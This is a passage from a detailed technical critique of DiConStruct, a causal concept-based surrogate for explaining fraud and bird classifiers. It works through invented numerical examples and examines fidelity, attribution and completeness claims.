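Moreira and colleagues list independent noise terms as a necessary condition for a causally valid explanation. Suppose thieves who take over an account tend to use a new device and order quickly. If the graph has neither an arrow between the new-device and fast-order concepts nor a concept for the takeover that causes both, the two concepts' noise terms will be correlated, and the model's estimates of the effects of interventions would be unreliable.

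To push the noise terms towards independence, the training procedure adds a second network, called a discriminator. Moreira and colleagues adapted the idea from work by Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih in 2018. It works like this:

1. Run a batch of payments through the exogenous network. The result is a table with one row per payment and one column per concept.
2. Make a copy and shuffle each column separately. Every column keeps its values, but the shuffling breaks any link between columns.
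3. Train the discriminator to estimate the probability p that a given row is real and not shuffled.
4. Penalise the exogenous network by the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over the real rows.

The average in the last step approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the real combinations of noise terms with the combinations that would occur if the terms were independent.

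In a large batch, half the payments might have noise terms of 0.9 for the device and 0.8 for fast ordering, and the other half 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling adds the mixed rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) and makes all four combinations equally common. The rows (0.9, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2) each make up half of the real table and a quarter of the shuffled one, so the best possible discriminator gives each a probability p of 2/3 of being real. The penalty is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69. If the columns had been independent, the two tables would have the same distribution, p would be 1/2 and the penalty would be ln 1 = 0.

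The two networks train in alternation. The discriminator gets better at spotting real rows, and the exogenous network changes its outputs to make those rows harder to spot. If fast ordering is associated with suspicious devices, the concept predictions must still reflect that association, and an arrow from one concept to the other can produce it. If the graph had no path between them, the surrogate could satisfy the penalty only by predicting at least one of the concepts less well.

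The penalty is optional, and Moreira and colleagues trained half of their variants without it, although they call independence necessary. They selected the best surrogates by fidelity and concept accuracy alone, and they report no measure of how independent the noise terms became. Even a low penalty would not show that the noise terms are independent, because a poorly trained discriminator also fails to tell real rows from shuffled ones.

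### The equation for each concept

The structural equations add things up on the scale of logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.73, 2 for 0.88 and −2 for 0.12. The sigmoid function, σ, turns a logit back into a probability. The predicted probability of concept k is

ĉ_k = σ( b_k + logit(u_k) + sum over parents j of w_jk × logit(ĉ_j) )

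Here b_k is a constant called the bias, and w_jk is the weight of the arrow from parent j to concept k. The score has a similar equation, but without a noise term:

ŷ = σ( b_S + sum over parents j of w_jS × logit(ĉ_j) )

Each equation takes the values of the parents as input, so the computation starts with the concepts that have no parents, continues with their children, and reaches the score last. Since the score has no noise term, the concepts with arrows into it have to account for everything the black box does. Moreira and colleagues therefore make completeness their other necessary condition.

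Because DiConStruct works with logits, a concept can either raise or lower its children in the causal graph. A concept that is probably absent has a negative logit, so it lowers a child when the weight is positive and raises it when the weight is negative. In Moreira and colleagues' toy example about heart attacks, a low likelihood of smoking lowers cholesterol and raises body weight. In the fraud model, a good customer history can therefore lower the score, and its absence can raise it. A concept with a probability of exactly 0.5 has a logit of 0 and contributes nothing.

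### An invented payment

Take a graph with two concepts, a suspicious device (D) and fast ordering (H). The arrows go from D to H, from D to the score and from H to the score. All the numbers here are invented:

- The noise logits are 1.0 for D and −0.5 for H.
- The weights are 0.8 from D to H, 1.5 from D to the score and 1.0 from H to the score.
- The score's bias is −2, and the two concepts have no bias.

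| Variable | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious device (D) | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Fast ordering (H) | −0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Score | −2 + 1.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.450 |

The device affects the score in two ways. It adds 1.5 to the score's logit directly, and it raises the logit of fast ordering from −0.5 to 0.3. Without the arrow from D to H, fast ordering would have had a probability of 0.378, and the surrogate would have counted it as absent.

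### The training loss

All parts of the surrogate except the discriminator train together on the loss

L = γ × L_independence + β × L_concepts + L_distillation

The independence loss is the discriminator's penalty. The other two are cross-entropies, as in ConceptDistil. One compares the concept predictions with the labels and the other compares the surrogate's score with the black box's. (The paper prints both without the minus sign that makes a cross-entropy something to minimise.)

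For example, suppose the black box gave the invented payment a score of 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the surrogate's score of 0.450 has a distillation loss of 1.09, and a perfect copy would have a loss of 0.72. Training can close this gap by increasing the weights of the arrows into the score. It can also increase D's noise logit, which raises the score both directly and through H. That would reduce the distillation loss even if the analysts had labelled the device "not suspicious", but it would then increase the concept loss. The factor β sets the weight of the concept loss, so at β = 0 the concept labels have no influence, as in ConceptDistil at λ = 1.

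The factor γ plays the same role for independence, and at γ = 0 the discriminator has no influence. The discriminator's penalty directly affects only the exogenous network, though the arrow weights may change to compensate for what the noise terms can no longer represent.

### Fixed weights and local weights

The equations so far describe what Moreira and colleagues call the global version, in which training fixes one weight for each arrow and uses it for every payment. This version is linear on the logit scale, so raising D's logit by 1 raises the score's logit by 1.5 directly and by another 0.8 × 1.0 through H, for a total of 2.3. The effect on the score depends on the payment's starting score. An increase of 2.3 in the logit raises the invented payment's score from 0.450 to 0.891, but it raises the score of a payment that starts at a logit of −6 from 0.002 to 0.024.

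If the graph has no arrows between concepts, the global version reduces to a distilled CBM whose second stage is a logistic regression. Each concept depends only on its own noise term and bias, and the score is a weighted sum of concept logits passed through a sigmoid. Moreira and colleagues included such a "trivial" graph in their experiments for comparison.

In the local version, a small function replaces the fixed weight on each arrow. The function for the arrow from j to k is W_jk(u, y_B), where u is the list of all the noise terms and y_B is the black box's actual score for the payment. Each payment therefore gets its own set of weights, and the local surrogate receives as an input the score it is supposed to reproduce. Moreira and colleagues openly state that they added the score to improve fidelity, and they credit it for the local version's advantage over other surrogates. They switched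 this input on or off during tuning, so some local surrogates did not use it. Among the surrogates of LightGBM, the group that used it had by far the highest fidelity.

The invented payment shows how much freedom this allows. If the black box's score was 0.8, its logit is 1.386. The bias is −2, so the two concepts together have to contribute 3.386. D has a logit of 1.0 and H a logit of 0.3, and many pairs of weights will do:

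| Weight from D | Weight from H | Surrogate's score | Score with D's logit at −2, H fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.386 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 2.000 | 4.620 | 0.800 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 11.287 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

All three surrogates have perfect fidelity on this payment, but the device explains the entire score in the top row and none of it in the bottom row. The concept loss is the same for all three, because it depends on the concept predictions, which are the same in every row. Only the distillation loss trains the weights into the score, and it is also the same for all three. In practice the same functions have to work for every payment, which restricts them somewhat. But a function that is given y_B can adjust its weights to match the score for nearly any payment, as long as at least one parent's logit is not too close to 0.

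The local version also departs from the definition of a structural causal model in the paper's appendix, where each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise term. In the local version, the equation for fast ordering also depends on the noise terms of all the other concepts and on the black box's score, y_B, because these help set the weights of its incoming arrows. A change in y_B can therefore change the prediction for fast ordering, even though the graph has no arrow from the score to fast ordering. The global version doesn't have this problem.

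A model can use different weights for each payment and still meet the definition. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, but it is a self-explaining classifier rather than a surrogate, so it has no black-box score to use. Each concept is a weighted sum of its parents, and a separate network computes the weights for each case from that concept's own noise term alone. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise lets each concept depend only on its parents and its own exogenous variables.

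Restricting the weights in this way does not force all the information through the concepts. The noise terms in De Felice and colleagues' model are long vectors that can carry a good deal of information about the input. In a test on synthetic medical data, they removed some of the concepts. A CBM with a linear second stage then predicted shortness of breath with 56.0% accuracy, while their model reached 70.8%, almost the same as the 71.0% of a network without concepts. De Felice and colleagues count this as a strength because their aim is accurate prediction. In a surrogate, it would be a warning sign, because the weights would be supplying information that the concepts lack. DiConStruct's noise terms are single numbers, so they can carry less information, but its local weights can use all of them at once, along with the score.

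### Setting a concept to present or absent

To calculate a concept attribution, DiConStruct estimates what the score would have been if the concept had been present or absent. Moreira and colleagues do this with Pearl's three-step procedure. They take the noise terms that the exogenous network predicted for this payment, apply do(C := present) or do(C := absent), and subtract the original score from the new one.

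In the local version, the noise terms and the black box's score stay fixed, so the weights do too. The answer to "what if the device had been ordinary?" therefore depends on weights that the surrogate computed using the actual score of 0.8.

A concept can't be set to exactly 1 or 0, because the corresponding logits are infinite. Moreira and colleagues instead follow Koh and colleagues in using values that occur in the training data. "Present" means the 95th percentile of the concept's predicted values, and "absent" means the 5th. This keeps the intervention within the range the surrogate was trained on, but "present" may not correspond to a high probability. For example, high-speed ordering is rare, and the network may give it a probability above 0.5 in fewer than 5% of payments. The value for "present" would then be below 0.5.

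More extreme values would make the attributions nearly useless, because any concept with a non-zero weight could then push the score all the way to 0 or 1. This may have happened in the paper's comparison of how much attributions vary from case to case. For the global versions, the variance with concepts set to present equals the variance with concepts set to absent, to within 0.01 percentage points. We would expect this if the score went to 1 or 0 every time, because the change would then be 1 − ŷ or −ŷ, and both have the same variance as ŷ.

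For the invented payment, suppose the percentiles for D correspond to logits of 2 and −2. The new score depends on whether fast ordering responds to the change in the device or keeps its old logit of 0.3.

| | H responds | H held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Device present (logit 2) | 0.891 | 0.786 |
| Change | +0.441 | +0.336 |
| Device absent (logit −2) | 0.001 | 0.009 |
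| Change | −0.449 | −0.441 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.890 | 0.777 |

If H responds, its logit under "present" becomes −0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.1, and the score's logit becomes −2 + 3 + 1.1 = 2.1. If H stays fixed, the score's logit becomes −2 + 3 + 0.3 = 1.3.

The last row is what the analyst would see. In their example of a finished explanation, Moreira and colleagues add the absolute values of the two changes and show one bar per concept. This keeps the chart simple but hides the direction of the effect. A good customer history that lowers the fraud score gets a bar to the right, just like a suspicious device that raises it.

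It also makes the bar measure how far the device could move the score. The original score usually lies between the two new ones, so it cancels out when the absolute changes are added, leaving the distance between the scores for "absent" and "present". A second payment with the same numbers except a noise logit of −1 for D, which suggests an ordinary device, scores only 0.008. If H responds, the device still gets an attribution of 0.890, because neither new score depends on what the device was like originally. An analyst who reads the bar as the reason for the present score would be wrong about this payment.

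Moreira and colleagues' paper explains a real transaction from the fraud data with a causal graph and a bar chart. In the graph, each concept is a circle, shaded from white for unlikely to black for likely, and the arrows are blue where a concept raises the next one and red where it lowers it. The colour depends on the product of weight and logit, so the same arrow may be blue for one payment and red for another, even in the global version. "Suspicious device" has the longest bar in the chart and a strong blue arrow to the score. The chart's scale ends at 0.16, so this concept moves the payment's score far less than the device does in the invented example. The customer also lacks a good history, which, according to the graph, raises the probability of several suspicious concepts downstream.

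### Total effect or direct effect?

Moreira and colleagues call their measure the "total concept effect". A total effect includes effects that reach the score through other concepts, so changing the device concept should also change fast ordering. But they describe the prediction step as keeping all other concept predictions at their original values, which would make the measure a direct effect. For the invented payment, a suspicious device changes the score by +0.441 if the effect is total and by +0.336 if it is direct.

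The word "remaining" might be used loosely to mean only the concepts that are not downstream of the one being set. The appendix leaves this unclear, since it mentions both direct and indirect effects as possible attributions. The distinction doesn't matter for a concept with no arrows to other concepts, like H in the example, because its total and direct effects are the same. In the trivial graph, this is true of every concept.

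Holding the other concepts fixed is legitimate as long as the explanation correctly names the effect being measured. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same approach, adding a layer of concepts to an already trained network. Each concept is a vector. The researchers replace one vector, leave the others alone, and record the change in the output. They call the result an indirect effect because it is the part of the input's influence that passes through that concept. The same operation therefore gives an indirect effect in their paper, a direct effect in Pearl's terms when the concept is the cause, and apparently a total effect for Moreira and colleagues. Rountree and colleagues also specify that their effects belong to the model they built around the network and are not claims about what changing the input would do.

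The choice matters most for concepts near the top of the graph. Suppose the invented graph had no arrow from D to the score, so the device could affect the score only through fast ordering. The score would then be 0.154, and setting D's logit to 2 would raise it to 0.289 if H responded. With H held fixed, the score would not change, and the analyst would see no bar for D, even though it started the chain. In De Felice and colleagues' model, by contrast, an intervention on an early concept passes to everything downstream.

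If DiConStruct holds the other concepts fixed, the intervention does not use the arrows between concepts. The arrows help determine the original concept predictions, but any graph that gave the same predictions and the same equation for the score would give the same bars. In the paper's fraud example, the analyst could see from the arrows that the missing customer history makes other concepts more likely, but the bar for customer history would leave out that influence.

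## How closely do DiConStruct and its rivals match the black box?

A DiConStruct explanation describes the surrogate, so it is of little use unless the surrogate's scores match the black box's. Moreira and colleagues say in their abstract that DiConStruct matches the black box "with higher fidelity than other concept explainability baselines". This holds for the local version, which can use the black box's score as an input. The global version doesn't use that score as an input, and its fidelity is about the same as a distilled CBM's.

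### Three black boxes and 2,400 surrogates

The bird data consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the black box classifies each bird as a warbler or not. About 12.6% are warblers. The annotations cover 28 kinds of attribute, such as eye colour and bill shape. Moreira and colleagues turned each one into a yes-or-no concept by asking whether the bird has the most common value, so eye colour became "black eyes". They then kept the seven concepts that best tracked the black box's score, which favours every concept-based surrogate in the comparison. Seven concepts picked by an ornithologist who had not seen the scores might well have given lower fidelity.

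The fraud experiments use two black boxes, LightGBM and a neural network, with the six concepts and the concept teachers from ConceptDistil. As before, the surrogates were trained and tested only on uncertain payments, 21.6% of which were fraudulent.

DiConStruct comes in four variants (global or local, with or without the independence penalty). Moreira and colleagues combined each variant with four causal graphs and three black boxes, for 48 experiments. In each, they trained 50 surrogates with randomly chosen settings, or 2,400 in all. They compared the surrogates with a self-explaining joint CBM, a distilled CBM, a plain student without concepts and a concept-only network.

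For each experiment, the paper draws 20 of the 50 surrogates at random and picks the one with the highest sum of fidelity and concept accuracy on validation data. It repeats this 1,000 times and averages the test results of the chosen surrogates. The standard deviations therefore measure how much the results depend on luck in the search for good settings, not how much they would change with different test data.

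| Test fidelity | Birds | Fraud, neural network | Fraud, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global DiConStruct | 94.3% | 96.6% | 92.0–92.5% |
| Local DiConStruct | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4–99.5% |
| Distilled CBM | 93.9% | 96.2% | not reported |
| Plain student | 96.3% | 97.9% | 90.8% |

(The DiConStruct rows are for the variants without the independence penalty. Adding it changed fidelity by less than half a point for the two neural networks. The LightGBM ranges cover the four causal graphs, while the other columns show the graph that did best on validation data.)

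### Where the higher fidelity comes from

The local version's scores differed from the black box's by 0.012 on average for birds and 0.007 for the fraud network, while the distilled CBM's differed by 0.061 and 0.038. The global version beat the distilled CBM by only 0.4 percentage points on each, which for birds is less than one standard deviation. DiConStruct also had a slight advantage in selection, because it could use the best of four graphs and the CBM had only one design.

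Moreira and colleagues are more careful in their results section than in their abstract. They call the global version's fidelity "comparable" to that of the baselines and attribute the local version's advantage to its extra input.

The plain student's results support their explanation. The student doesn't have to predict concepts, so Bento and colleagues treat its fidelity as an upper bound for a surrogate that does. Local DiConStruct exceeds this bound by 2.5 points on birds and 1.4 on the fraud network because it receives the black box's score, which the student lacks. A model that receives the score could reach 100% fidelity by returning it without using any concepts, so 99% is not evidence that the concepts account for the black box's behaviour. A fair comparison would give the score to both DiConStruct and the distilled CBM, or to neither. Some of the local surrogates ran without the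 score, but the paper doesn't report their fidelity separately.

For LightGBM, Moreira and colleagues report no fidelity for the distilled CBM, so the headline claim can't be checked there. The global surrogates beat the plain student by one to two points. The black box's score can't explain that gap here, but a change in the payments over time might. The training, validation and test payments follow one another chronologically. On the validation payments, the student and the global surrogates were level at about 93.5%. On the later test payments, the student lost 2.9 points and the global surrogates lost between 1.1 and 1.5. LightGBM's recall also fell, from 78.4% to 68.3%, which again suggests that the payments had changed.

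Having to work through concepts may make a surrogate more robust to such changes, but the student may also just have been weak. Bento and colleagues trained a plain student on a LightGBM model with the same recall, and it reached 93.3% on a test sample of the same size, higher than global DiConStruct with any graph. They reported the best of 50 tuned models, which is more generous than averaging over many searches. ConceptDistil reached 91.4% in that study, about a point below global DiConStruct. Moreira and colleagues did not include ConceptDistil among their baselines.

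### How much task performance did the joint CBM lose?

The case for using a surrogate depends on how much worse a self-explaining model performs. At a 5% false positive rate, the joint CBM found 67.3% of the warblers and the black box found 79.1%. For fraud, the joint CBM's recall was 47.5%, against 63.4% for the neural network and 68.3% for LightGBM. Moreira and colleagues attribute the lower recall to training one model for two tasks, but neither comparison is strong evidence for that.

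On the bird validation images, the joint CBM had slightly better recall than the black box, 79.3% against 77.9%. If the two tasks had been in conflict, we would expect its recall to have suffered there too. The CBM seems to have generalised badly to new photographs. Part of its drop on the test images may come from selection, because the validation set has only 1,176 images, perhaps 150 of them of warblers, and a model picked for doing well on so few is likely to do worse elsewhere. But the black box's recall did not fall on the test images.

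For fraud, the two models were probably not tested on the same payments. Moreira and colleagues write that they trained and tested their surrogates and baselines on the sample of uncertain payments. But their figure for LightGBM, 68.31%, is identical to the one Bento and colleagues measured on the full test set of a million payments. Moreira and colleagues compare the neural network directly with LightGBM, so the network's recall presumably comes from the full set too.

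This would make a large difference. The full set has about 980,000 legitimate payments, so a 5% false positive rate allows 49,000 false alarms. The test sample has 107,000 payments, of which roughly 84,000 are legitimate, so the same rate allows only about 4,200. The legitimate payments in the sample are also the ones that look most like fraud. Any model's recall would therefore be lower on the sample. On the full set, the similar self-explaining model that Bento and colleagues tested was only five points below their neural network. Building concepts into the fraud classifier thus probably lowers its score by much closer to 5 points than to the 16 that the DiConStruct paper implies.

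### How far would guessing get?

A model that ignores its input can still score above zero on both fidelity and concept accuracy. The DiConStruct paper lists how common each concept is, so we can calculate the concept accuracy of always guessing the more common value. For example, 26.5% of the birds have a black nape, so always answering "no" is right 73.5% of the time. The first row of this table shows the average over the concepts, which we calculated from the paper's figures and which the paper does not report.

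| Concept accuracy | Birds | Fraud, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner value | 65.9% | 81.7% |
| Global DiConStruct | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| Local DiConStruct | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Distilled CBM | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Concept-only network | 76.1% | 82.3% |

All the models are clearly better than guessing on birds, by nine or ten points, but less than one point better on fraud. The analysts' test set has 506 payments and six concepts, or 3,036 judgements, so global DiConStruct got about 27 more right than guessing would. Even that gain is uncertain, because the concept frequencies come from a larger set of 2,440 annotated payments, and guessing could easily do a point better or worse on the 506 test payments.

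The fraud concept predictions may still be useful. A rare concept such as high-speed ordering might get a probability of 0.3 in suspicious payments and 0.05 in others. That would separate the two groups well, but with a threshold of 0.5 the concept would be counted as absent every time. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and the concept-only network reached an AUC of about 78%. Moreira and colleagues give no AUC for DiConStruct. From the accuracy figures alone, the merchant can't tell whether an explanation that mentions a suspicious device is more reliable than a guess.

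Fidelity can be treated in the same way. A surrogate that gives every bird a score of 0 has an average error equal to the black box's average score. If that average is close to the share of warblers, 12.6%, the useless surrogate has a fidelity of about 87%. (This too is a calculation, and it rests on an assumption about the scores, whose distribution the paper doesn't give.)

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds such a comparison into the measure itself. The skill of a surrogate is

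skill = 1 − (surrogate's error) / (reference model's error)

where the reference can be a constant. A perfect copy has a skill of 1, and a surrogate no better than the reference has a skill of 0. Burger uses squared errors, but the formula also works with the absolute errors behind the fidelity figures. With a constant 0 as the reference, the bird results become:

| Birds | Fidelity | Skill |
|---|---|---|
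| Constant score of 0 | 87.4% | 0 |
| Distilled CBM | 93.9% | 0.52 |
| Global DiConStruct | 94.3% | 0.55 |
| Plain student | 96.3% | 0.71 |
| Local DiConStruct | 98.8% | 0.90 |

The surrogate's 94% fidelity means that it removed only about half of the error that a constant prediction would make. The local version's 0.90 is still not comparable with the other results, because that version receives the black box's score as an input, so its natural baseline is a model that returns that score.

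The calculation would be too speculative for fraud. If the scores in the sample averaged 21.6%, the same as the fraud rate, a constant prediction of 0 would have a fidelity of 78%, but a better constant could score well above that.

### Do more varied attributions make better explanations?

Moreira and colleagues also measured how much the concept attributions vary between cases. If "suspicious device" got the same bar for every payment, the chart would describe only the model in general, not the payment the analyst is reviewing. Their measure, attribution diversity, is the variance of a concept's attributions over all test cases, averaged over the concepts.

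| Attribution diversity | Birds, set to absent | Birds, set to present | Fraud network, set to absent | Fraud network, set to present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global DiConStruct | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Local DiConStruct | 12.1% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 33.1% |
| Joint CBM | 3.7% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The local version has the most diverse attributions, as we would expect from a model that computes new weights for each case. But diversity is not evidence that the attributions are right, since random attributions would also be diverse.

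The 33.1% diversity figure looks more like a warning. If making a device suspicious could only raise a fraud score, the attributions for "present" would all lie between 0 and 1. Their variance couldn't exceed 25%, which it reaches when half of them are 0 and half are 1. The same limit applies to a concept that can only lower the score, such as a good customer history. An average of 33.1% over six concepts is therefore possible only if at least one of them raises the score of some payments and lowers the score of others. Some sign changes are harmless. Setting a concept to "present" means using its 95th percentile, which slightly lowers the concept in the roughly one payment in twenty that was already above it. Larger reversals could reflect real interactions in the black box, but they could also come from local weights that were free to take almost any value, and the diversity figure can't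 distinguish the two.

The paper also plots the attributions of two surrogates of the fraud network, both with the trivial graph. In one, each concept's attributions cluster around a single value, with a diversity of 4%. In the other, they spread over the whole range from −1 to 1, with a diversity of 23%. Moreira and colleagues describe both as high-performing, meaning a fidelity above 90% and a concept accuracy above 73%, although guessing would easily pass the accuracy threshold. An analyst could therefore get quite different explanations for the same payments depending on which surrogate the merchant had installed.

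Burger found a milder version of this problem with LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around each case. The black box was a random forest trained on census records, and he explained 250 of its predictions several times, shuffling the surrogates' training samples in different ways. The surrogates' squared error on nearby records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of the explanations. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it in 8%.

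### Better ways to measure agreement

An average error also ignores the order of the cases. Suppose the black box gives three payments scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the surrogate gives them 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Fidelity is 98.7%, but the order is reversed, so a rank correlation, which compares only the orderings, would be −1. This matters to a merchant who reviews the riskiest payments first.

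Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, show that some measures can miss serious errors in an explanation. For an image classifier with 101 object classes, they built a perfect explanation from the weights of the classifier's last layer, then replaced each concept's importance with a random number. A linear surrogate built from the randomized explanation still chose the same top class as the classifier for 97.5% of the images, but the rank correlation between the two models' class scores fell from 1 to 0.13. One older measure gave the randomized explanation a perfect score because its surrogate never used the importances.

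Their test is easy to adapt. One could train DiConStruct again with shuffled concept labels, so that "suspicious device" no longer means anything, and see whether fidelity drops. If the local version still reached 99%, its fidelity would owe nothing to what the concepts mean. Moreira and colleagues report no experiment of this kind. (A fraud classifier has only one score per payment, so a rank correlation would have to compare payments instead of classes.)

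Where the errors fall also matters. Burger trained a neural network on a two-dimensional toy problem, chose 50 points at which it was undecided, with scores between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a surrogate around each. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall but only 0.26 close to the point. The larger errors there had little effect on the overall average because only 4.3% of the test points lay that close.

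DiConStruct uses one surrogate for all cases, so these numbers don't carry over to it, but an average over all cases can mislead in the same way. Testing on uncertain payments helps, but reporting fidelity for the payments that analysts actually review would help more. The merchant in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues reviewed payments with scores between 0.5 and 0.617 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The global surrogates of LightGBM were off by nearly 0.08 on average, more than the distance from the middle of that band to either edge. With errors that large, the surrogate would often explain a score that the merchant would have accepted or refused automatically.

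When one class is rare, papers should also report fidelity for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this practice for imbalanced data. The global surrogate's average error on birds was 0.057. If all of that error came from the warblers, the average error on a warbler would be 0.45. The published average doesn't rule out this extreme case.

Finally, a surrogate may match the black box on familiar cases but not on unfamiliar ones. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions on held-out homes from the same range, but only 29% for the poorest 10%. For the richest 10%, the network predicted prices much less accurately,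 and the surrogate's predictions were closer to the true prices than the network's. This decline did not show up in the surrogate's fidelity, which stayed at about 65%.

That test used real homes. Inventing unfamiliar cases is harder because many are impossible. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73% of the results broke a basic constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have zero for both, and noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. A surrogate's errors on such records don't matter much. Resampling from similar real records avoided the problem but kept the test close to familiar data. The relevant cases for a concept attribution lie somewhere in between, such as a payment like this one but with an ordinary device.

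No single number covers all of this, and some researchers now report several. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, audit concept explanations of retinal images for fidelity, faithfulness, stability, consistency and whether they point to the right part of the image. They compared concepts from an image-segmentation model with concepts from a vision-language model. The surrogate for the segmentation model had the higher fidelity, but the vision-language model did better on faithfulness for blood vessels and was more stable under some kinds of image damage. (Their surrogates imitate the concept outputs, not a classifier's final score.)

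### What a close imitation can leave out

Even a surrogate with high fidelity on ordinary cases may miss the part of the black box's behavior that makes it worth using. Eshbaugh showed this with data on medical insurance costs. He trained a neural network and a linear model on the true costs, then trained a second linear model as a surrogate to imitate the network. He scored the models by R², the share of variance that a model accounts for.

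| | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate, compared with the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Neural network, compared with true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model, compared with true costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate, compared with true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely, but it predicted costs less well than a linear model fitted without the network. This is partly because the ordinary linear model is the best linear fit to the true costs in the training data, so no other linear model could be expected to beat it. The surrogate is also linear, so it could not reproduce the network's advantage, which comes from nonlinear patterns. Its fidelity of 0.92 was a surprisingly poor guide to this loss. The network's advantage over the linear model was 9% of the variance in costs, and the surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's predictions. A surrogate can therefore miss a small share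 of the variance in a network's predictions and still lose nearly all of the network's advantage over a linear model.

This result comes from one small dataset and a linear surrogate, and DiConStruct is more flexible, but the merchant is in a similar position. LightGBM is worth keeping because it catches several percentage points more fraud than simpler models, and the global surrogate's scores differ from LightGBM's by nearly 0.08 on average. If those errors are concentrated in payments where LightGBM detects patterns that simpler models miss, the analyst will get good explanations of the obvious frauds but poor explanations of the ones that justify using a black box.

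It would be easy to check whether this happens. The surrogate produces its own score for every payment, so one could measure how much fraud it would catch by itself and compare that with how much LightGBM catches on the same payments. Moreira and colleagues don't report this. The task performance their tables give for DiConStruct is that of the black box.

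## How much of a black box can a fixed set of concepts account for?

Better training can remove part of a surrogate's error, but not the part that comes from the bottleneck. The surrogate must give payments with the same concept values the same score, even if the black box gives one 0.2 and another 0.8.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the idea of a sufficient set of concepts a formula:

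completeness = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess)

A_model is the network's accuracy on the true labels, A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone. To estimate A_concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network that maps the concept scores back into one of the original network's layers, and the remaining layers then make the prediction. Completeness is 1 if A_concepts equals A_model and 0 if it equals A_guess.

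Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and can't simply be divided among them. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows whether each of nine out of ten concepts is present still can't tell whether the total is odd, so those nine have a completeness of 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1.

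Because the formula uses true labels, it can be misleading about how well concepts account for a particular model. Suppose a black-box binary classifier and the best predictor that uses only concepts are each right 80% of the time, but make their mistakes on different cases. Completeness is then 1, although the two disagree on 40% of cases.

For a surrogate, the target is the black box's own output, which removes this problem. The black box always agrees with itself, so A_model is 1, and A_concepts is the highest rate of agreement with the black box that the concepts allow. If that rate is 90% and guessing gives 50%, completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. For scores instead of classes, we can use 1 minus the ratio of the smallest error possible with the concepts to the smallest error possible with a constant. This is the highest skill, in Burger's sense, that a surrogate using only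 the concepts could have.

### The fidelity limit

The smallest error possible with the concepts follows from a short calculation. Put all payments with the same concept values into one group. A surrogate that sees only the concepts has to give every payment in the group the same score, a. If s is the black box's score, then within the group

average of (s − a)² = variance of s + (mean of s − a)²

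The surrogate can make the second term zero by setting a to the group's mean score, but it can't change the first term. So the average squared error over all payments can't be lower than the average variance within groups, whether the surrogate is a weighted sum, a neural network or a structural causal model.

Fidelity in this literature mostly uses absolute errors, for which the best guess is the median. Raising a slightly brings it closer to the scores above it and takes it further from the scores below. This reduces the total error as long as more scores lie above a than below, so the error is smallest when the two sides balance. Therefore

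highest possible fidelity = 1 − average distance between a payment's score and its group's median

Suppose a fifth of all payments fall into a group in which half the scores are 0.2 and half are 0.8. Any single guess between these values is off by 0.3 on average, because the two errors always add up to 0.6. If the surrogate matches the scores of all other payments exactly, its average error is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and its fidelity is 94%. More training data or a better causal graph would not raise this fidelity.

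Six yes-or-no concepts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the 107,000 test payments in the fraud experiments average about 1,700 per combination. How much the concepts can account for is limited by how much the black box's scores vary among payments with the same concepts, not by the number of combinations. If the combinations happened to sort payments by score, 64 evenly spaced values could match every score to within 0.008.

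A merchant could estimate the limit from annotated payments. The retailer in the fraud experiments had 2,643, or about 41 per combination of concepts if spread evenly. Rare combinations would have only one or two payments, so their medians would fit those payments too closely and make the limit look higher than it is. A safer method is to train a flexible model to predict the black box's score from the concept labels, then measure the model's error on payments held back from training.

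Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, recommend nearly the same check before anyone builds a CBM. They suggest training several predictors on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one. If even the most flexible predictor is not accurate enough, the concepts are probably incomplete. When they removed a large share of the concepts, the accuracy of such a predictor fell from 100% to 83.6% on a bird dataset and from 99.9% to 84.0% on skin lesions.

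### When a model beats the limit

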